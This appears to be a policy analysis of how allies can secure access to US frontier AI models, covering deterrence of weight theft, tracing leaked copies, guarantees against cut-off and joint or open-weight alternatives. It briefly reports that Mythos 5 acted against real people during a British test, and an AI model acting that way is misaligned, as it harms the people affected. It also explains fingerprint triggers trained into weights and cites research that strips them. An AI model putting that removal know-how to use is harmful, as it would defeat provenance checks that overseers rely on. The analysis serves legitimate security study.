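Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. A partner that stole the April model and lost access to later ones would soon be defending its networks with an old model against attackers who might have newer ones. The supplier's main leverage is therefore its ability to withhold future models.

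Suppose that a partner would gain 20, once, by defecting, and values access at 5 a year. Its discount factor is 0.9, which means that a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now. If the supplier catches it and expels it permanently from next year, the partner loses

5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.9³ + … = 5 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45

With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.5 × 45 = 22.5. That exceeds the gain of 20, so the partner complies. At 40%, the expected loss is 18, so the partner defects. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of detection is 20 ÷ 45, or about 44%.

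The gain of 20 itself depends on how fast models age. A stolen copy worth 11 in its first year, and half as much in each later year, has a discounted value of

11 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 20

If progress speeds up and the copy keeps only a quarter of its value each year, the total falls to about 14, and a detection rate of 40% is enough to deter theft. Retransferring a list of unrepaired flaws is harder to deter this way, because the partner can sell the whole list at once, while it is still valuable.

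Short punishments deter little. Under a three-year ban, like the one on Toshiba and Kongsberg, this partner would lose only 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 12, so it would defect even if it were certain of being caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the ban would have to last 21 years. New Zealand waited about that long for full intelligence sharing, but few people would expect a supplier of AI models to keep up a ban for two decades, especially one that earns money from access. Letting a partner return only after it makes repairs, as happened with Israel, is a more believable threat, but it deters less unless the repairs are burdensome or the partner also loses something else, such as aid.

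An unreliable supplier also weakens its own threat. Suppose the partner thinks there is a 10% chance each year of losing access permanently for reasons unrelated to its conduct, such as an order like the one in June 2026. Future access is then worth

5 × 0.81 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 21

instead of 45. The supplier would need to detect about 94% of breaches to deter the partner. A good rival model has a similar effect, because the partner loses only the difference between the two.

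The calculation treats the partner as a single decision-maker, but Japan was not one. Toshiba Machine's executives stood to win orders for their company, while the whole country suffered from the quarrel with Washington. The threat of losing access will restrain a government, but not necessarily an engineer bribed by a foreign intelligence service. The ally has to pass the threat on to companies and individuals through its own criminal law, security checks and contracts, and the supplier can reasonably ask to see them.

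### Tracing a leaked copy

The chance of detection depends partly on whether a supplier that finds a stolen model can tell where it came from. The supplier has to establish separately that the model descends from its own and which partner's copy it came from.

Model fingerprints help identify a leaked model's origin. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Such a test could show that a suspicious model descends from Mythos, but not which ally leaked it, because every ally's copy has the same origin.

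To distinguish the copies, the supplier has to mark them before delivery. It can make tiny changes to the weights, which identify the copy if the supplier later obtains the leaked file. It can also train each copy to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, then put those questions to any suspicious model it can reach online. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues added 24,576 question-and-answer pairs to a model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse. The pairs persisted after ordinary further training. Having many pairs helps because the supplier has to reveal some questions to prove its case, and a thief can then block them.

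These marks are technically backdoors, though harmless ones. A partner that scans its copy for hidden triggers may find them and suspect sabotage, so the supplier should tell the partner that its copy is marked without saying what the marks are.

The main weakness of these marks is that someone can deliberately remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent marking schemes and defeated all of them while keeping the models useful. Two partners could also compare their copies to look for the marks. Marks should therefore catch a careless leaker or an ordinary thief more often than a skilled intelligence service.

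If a partner has only remote access, and so holds no copy of the model to mark, the supplier can put a statistical pattern in the answers it sends. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on such answers picks up traces of the pattern. When they had the suspect model's weights, they could detect the traces with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, even if only 5% of the training text carried the pattern. If the supplier used a different pattern for each ally, it could identify the account that someone used for distillation.

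The supplier is unlikely to blame the wrong ally because of a chance match. Suppose each copy has ten secret questions, and an unmarked model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each. If the supplier requires three matches, an innocent copy will reach that number by chance in about one in 9,000 tests. With 15 allies, the chance that at least one of them matches by accident is about one in 600.

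The greater danger is a genuine match that misleads investigators. A mark shows which copy leaked but not who took it, so an ally whose data centre was burgled looks the same as one that sold the weights. Anyone who steals the supplier's list of secret questions can train one ally's marks into a copy taken from somewhere else. If the developer leaves its own internal copies unmarked, investigators may look for the leak only among its allies. An adversary can also get technology by several routes, as Toshiba argued in claiming that the Soviet Union already had French submarine equipment (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*).

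The developer should therefore mark its internal copies too, and give a third party a hash of the full list of marks before delivering anything. The hash reveals nothing about the questions, but it prevents the supplier from inventing a match later. A match should lead to a query and a joint investigation of the site. The ally should be expelled only if other evidence shows that its government was responsible.

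Blaming the wrong ally also reduces deterrence. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of detection was enough to make the partner comply. If an honest partner has a 10% chance of expulsion for somebody else's leak, defecting raises its risk by only 40 percentage points. The added expected loss is 18 again, so the partner does better by defecting.

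## Guarantees against being cut off

A partner that keeps every term of an agreement can still lose access because of a trade dispute, a change of president or a conflict between the developer and its own government. Allies faced the same risk with satellite navigation, missiles and intelligence long before AI models.

### Why Europe built Galileo

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. Clinton ended this in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) and promised civilian users positions up to ten times more accurate.

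European governments approved funding for their own system, Galileo, in March 2002, although the Pentagon had tried to dissuade them. Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) describes a letter in which the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, warned of trouble for NATO operations. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* put the planned cost at 3.4 billion euros. Galileo had cost about 10 billion euros by the time it began its first services in December 2016.

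CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the reason for Galileo was fundamentally political and reflected some distrust of the United States. France's president, Jacques Chirac, had said that Europe would become an "American vassal" without it. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reported that the Commission also had a commercial worry, because nobody had guaranteed that better GPS services would be free, especially if GPS had a monopoly. Brookings (2016) points out that GPS users pay nothing and sign no contract, so nobody is liable to them if the signal fails. Galileo's planners meant to guarantee service to paying customers.

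In 2007 the United States decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the equipment for Selective Availability. This would make the decision of 2000 permanent, according to the US government's page *Selective Availability*. It was a stronger promise than Clinton's because a later president could not reverse it with a signature. But it covered only degraded accuracy, and Europeans also feared losing the signal altogether. American officials called a general shutdown inconceivable, according to SpaceNews, yet the Commission kept citing the danger.

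GPS was safer to depend on than a frontier model. A satellite broadcasts to every receiver below it, so the United States could not easily deny the civilian signal to Belgium without also denying it to American airliners overhead. A model developer can close one ministry's account and leave the others open. Europe still spent 10 billion euros to stop relying on GPS, so a letter promising continued access to Mythos is unlikely to satisfy it.

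The spending also gave Europe influence. After the Pentagon failed to talk Europe out of building Galileo, it negotiated to protect an American military signal. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to keep Galileo's signals clear of that signal and to make their civilian signals compatible.

### A cancelled missile and a week without intelligence

In 1960 Britain gave up its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. President Eisenhower's offer was subject to American priorities. By late 1962 Skybolt was over budget and had failed several tests, and Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, decided to cancel it. The United States had other missiles, but Britain had nothing else that could keep its bombers useful.

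Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met President Kennedy at Nassau that December and secured Polaris, a better weapon, which the two countries' project officers then brought into service. Macmillan had some leverage because American submarines were using a base in Scotland and Kennedy did not want to bring down a friendly government. An ally with less to offer might not have received a replacement.

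McNamara cancelled Skybolt because he thought it was a bad use of money, not to punish Britain. A developer might stop running a model for the same reason. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the leading laboratories have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, so one of them could fail or change owners. A guarantee that names a particular model is therefore worth less than one that entitles the partner to a replacement of similar ability.

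The United States cut Ukraine off deliberately. After President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, it suspended military aid and then, in early March, intelligence sharing. The American satellite company Maxar also cut off Ukrainian users who received its images through a US government programme. Washington resumed both aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

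Washington wanted Ukraine, which nobody had accused of leaking anything, to change its policy. It got that change in about a week because Ukraine was at war and its European allies could replace only part of what it had lost. Maxar's customers learned that relying on a private supplier offers little protection when the supplier's government pays for the service. An ally that lost Mythos while its hospitals were under cyberattack would be in a similar position and would probably concede as quickly.

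### Promises and who would enforce them

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent states negotiate standing assurances like those used for energy and defence supplies. The assurances would include published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies. Woodward and Rogoyski also want contracts with developers to include notice and a transition period, where a customer can get those terms.

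Each of these guarantees would have made a difference in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. With published criteria, allied agencies could have judged in advance whether Fable 5 was at risk of being switched off. An exemption for named hospitals, power companies and cyber agencies would have let their defenders keep working. The US Commerce Department wrote a similar exemption for American organisations within two weeks.

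During the shutdown, a White House official spoke of "an open line of communication with our allies", according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. This falls short of consultation, because an ally can use an open line to complain only after the decision. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, called for trusted partners to take part in the process so that all of them apply similar standards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle access disputes. It argues that the existing multilateral export-control bodies are too large and slow for the job, since they decide by consensus.

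Advance notice is the hardest promise for a supplier to make, because it could not reasonably wait 90 days to cut off access if criminals were already using the model to break into power stations. For emergencies, the agreement could instead allow a suspension without notice that lapses after, say, 14 days unless the supplier shows its evidence to a security-cleared official from the partner state. The June controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this rule Commerce would have had to show its evidence or lift them after 14.

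If the supplier broke all these promises and invoked national security, few courts could help the partner. The 2018 US export control act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review of government agencies. International trade law has an exception for essential security interests. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held in 2019 that it could review how a state uses this exception, but the United States maintains that each state judges this for itself, and the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum that December. A contract with the developer would probably excuse the developer from doing anything its government forbids.

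Written promises still have some value. They make a cut-off an open breach, which other allies will notice when they choose their own suppliers. The supplier state could also agree to pay a partner $50 million if it ends access for any reason other than a proven breach, and place the money with a bank in a third country. If the yearly chance of such a cut-off is 1%, the promise costs the supplier an average of $500,000 a year. At 10%, it costs $5 million. A government that calls a cut-off inconceivable should expect the promise to cost it little, so a refusal would give the partner some reason to doubt that claim. The payment would not protect a hospital on the night it lost the model, but it would help to pay for a substitute.

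### What allies could withhold

Without a court to enforce a guarantee of access, the partner needs to provide something the supplier would not want to lose. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential parts. The German Marshall Fund concludes that no credible system of export controls on frontier AI can work without such countries. Chatham House advises governments to find one or two such specialities and offer them in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models.

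Revenue also gives the supplier a reason to keep serving its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that American developers earn a growing amount abroad, but concede that a government order overrode this commercial interest in June.

An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, goes much further. It recommends that allies invest in American AI companies, host their data centres, and be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington denies them access. That threat might work once, but it would also confirm Washington's worst suspicion, that its secrets could end up in China. An ally that made the threat would be unlikely to receive a sealed copy of a model afterwards.

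Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, doubts the threat for another reason. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China. Allies could in principle combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian researchers and French electricity, and keep all of it from an American project. Because of this dependence, however, Belfield sees the option mainly as a way to persuade Washington to include its allies.

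The two sides' threats would also take effect at very different speeds. A developer can close an account in minutes. If ASML stopped delivering machines, American companies could keep using the chips they own, and the shortage would build up over months or years. ASML also depends on the United States, because it makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego. Most of the governments that want Mythos, including Norway's and Poland's, control no comparable bottleneck, so they would need the Dutch or the Japanese to take risks on their behalf.

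Europe has not yet asked for much in return for its part of the supply chain. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI, while the US government was still restricting their access to models. A more cautious agreement would have let them suspend their obligations if they lost access without having broken any terms.

### Owning a share of the model

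Allies that only buy access to a frontier model can be cut off. Owning a share of it may give them a vote on whether the service continues. Belfield proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for training frontier models. The computing cluster would be in the United States, protected by American security services.

The partnership could distribute a finished model in two ways. It could give users in every member country remote access through a central service, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model and serve its own users. Belfield compares the second to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. As with the fuel, inspectors would have to check that nobody diverted the weights or trained dangerous abilities into them.

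For a partner worried about being cut off, the choice of route matters more than membership. Turkey helped to build the F-35 and still lost its place in that programme. Under the central service, the United States would keep the power to cut off access. Belfield considers voting by consensus, by majority or in proportion to funding, but expects Washington to decide after notifying and consulting the other members. They could complain or leave, but leaving is a poor threat for a member that fears losing access, because it would be cutting itself off.

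Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes firmer rights for allies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The author presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong, but they make it testable. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight 15% between them, with the rest reserved for later members. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

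Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, however few votes they held. This protects their access if the treaty keeps the service running until a major vote ends it, because four allies can block that vote. But if every new model needs a major vote before members may use it, the United States can withhold the model by voting no.

The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. These measures would stop Washington from taking the model for itself, but they add new ways to lose it. If each of nine governments could use a switch alone, and each had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be

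1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. A partner that wants uninterrupted service should prefer a switch that needs several hands.

### A project without the United States

The other way to own a model is to build it without the supplier. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that middle-sized economies pool their computing power, researchers and data to train frontier models. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster to run it $20.6 billion, though they warn that such figures are unreliable. A group of these countries could afford to spend that much on every new generation of models, but few could do so alone.

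| | Belfield's partnership | Forethought's project | Abecassis and colleagues' project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The United States probably decides, after consulting | US majority; major decisions also need six of nine founders | Left to the founders; member states oversee managers with a free hand |
| Cost | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | Shared in proportion to votes; perhaps $1 trillion for one training run by 2030 | $6.6 billion a run and $20.6 billion a cluster in 2028 |
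| Control of weights | Central service, or copies for licensed bodies | Encrypted and divided among the founders | Licences, central hosting or open release, as the founders choose |

Europe's shortage of chips is an obstacle, as well as money. According to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), Europe had computing power equivalent to about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2026, while the United States had the equivalent of roughly 1.4 million. On current plans, Europe will have around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. The paper also finds that newer methods let data centres in several countries train one model together, which helps with scarce electricity and national rivalry over sites but does not increase the supply of chips.

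The gap between Europe and any one American developer is smaller than the totals suggest, because several developers divide the American share. If four of them split the 19.4 million chips equally, each would have about 4.9 million, and a project with all of Europe's 3.2 million would have about two-thirds as many. The project could not have all of Europe's chips, however, because European hospitals, banks and universities will want to use them for other work.

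In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a joint project would give its members a say in how developers train and test a model, which no access agreement provides. They cite the July incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people during a British test. They also admit that a project run by democracies would not automatically be careful.

Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, agrees that the frontier matters but calls any sovereign strategy short of competing there "sovereignty theatre". Even rich companies close to the frontier have struggled, and xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. Abecassis and colleagues reply that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for California long ago, so it is better evidence of where talent grows up than of who would move back.

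Even if the project succeeded, its members would still depend on Washington, because they would need advanced chips and American companies sell most of them. Depending on a supplier that can refuse the next shipment of hardware would be a real improvement over depending on one that can stop a model in minutes. But the project may take as long as Galileo did, and a government that fears a cut-off next year needs something sooner.

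### Stored weights as a fallback

Open-weight models are available now, and nobody can switch off a copy that a government has stored. Woodward and Rogoyski advise critical users to have two independent suppliers and one open-weight fallback, and to practise switching to it. They want the weights stored in the users' own country, with enough computing power to run them, because a foreign hosting service can close as suddenly as a developer's own. In June, the US government similarly told its national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

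They estimate that the computing infrastructure would cost roughly tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language or a specialized field would cost less than $10 million a model, and testing and trained staff would cost tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, not vendor quotes.

The smallest useful installation is much cheaper. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski price a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip with everything around it. At that rate 64 chips would cost

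64 × $30,000 to 64 × $50,000 ≈ $1.9 million to $3.2 million

A small cluster would probably cost more per chip, and it would serve an agency rather than a country. But even a small state can afford to keep its cyber defenders supplied with a capable model.

A stored copy of Kimi K3 would not match Mythos, because Kimi K3 trails the best American models by a wide margin at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity". They think it would handle much routine defence, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and prioritising repairs. It would protect least well against an attacker with a better model, who could find flaws that the defender's model misses. A stored copy also gets no updates, and the chips to run it still come mostly from American companies.

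Politics could also narrow this option. Reports in July that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models led 179 company founders and members of a trade group to defend open models, followed by a coalition including Microsoft and Nvidia. If a government waits until a crisis to download Kimi K3, its cloud company may no longer offer it. Abecassis and colleagues add that some open models' licences restrict military use, and that governments may stop developers from releasing the most dangerous future models. Allies therefore have reason to store the weights they can lawfully get today.

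### The supplier's objection, and an older model as a compromise

A supplier can object that a guarantee removes its best way to deter misuse. If the partner cannot lose access, it can pass on secrets or attack a neighbour without penalty.

The objection applies to an unconditional guarantee, but not to one that lapses when a breach is proven. The earlier example of a partner tempted to defect showed that the threat of expulsion is weaker when the partner might lose access anyway for reasons other than misuse. A supplier that promises to cut off access only for misuse therefore strengthens its threat, provided that the partner believes the promise.

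Since no court will make it believable, the supplier could hand over part of what it promises. It would give the partner permanent use of one fixed, older version of a model and keep its discretion over every newer one. Suppose that, in the same example, the old version would be worth 3 to the partner in the year after an expulsion, compared with 5 for full access, and half as much in each later year. With the same discount factor of 0.9, its total value is

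3 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 4.9

An expelled partner would then lose about 40 instead of 45, so the threat of expulsion would be only slightly weaker. The supplier would need to detect about 50% of breaches instead of 44%.

Deterrence survives because the old version becomes outdated, which also limits the guarantee's value to the partner. In the first year after a cut-off, the partner keeps 3 of its 5 units of value, enough to sit out a dispute like the one in March 2025 or to move to another supplier. Over the long run, it keeps 4.9 of 45. A guarantee that always stayed one version behind would be worth far more to the partner, at 27, but the partner would then lose only 18 if expelled. Because it could gain 20 by defecting, even certain detection would not deter it. A workable compromise is for the supplier to replace the fixed version every year if the partner has kept the terms, so that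 the partner has to trust the supplier only about the next delivery.

It is hard to choose which version to guarantee. If the version is a year old, Chinese models may already match it, so the supplier would risk little by handing it over, but the partner could download something about as capable. The partner would still benefit from having a model that its staff know and that allied testers have examined. A six-month-old model would be more useful but also more dangerous, and a supplier might reasonably leave out the ability to write exploits.

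A guarantee that the partner can keep using an older model depends on how that model is delivered. If it runs on the developer's servers, the partner has only another promise. A sealed copy held by the partner is better, but only if it can restart without a new key from the supplier. The two governments could leave the keys with a third country they both trust, which would release them unless a joint panel had found a breach. Washington could pressure that country, but it would have to do so openly and in violation of a written agreement. The partner should also insist on having the copy installed and tested before relying on the newer models, because the Commerce Department can stop a delivery with one letter but cannot retrieve a running copy that way.
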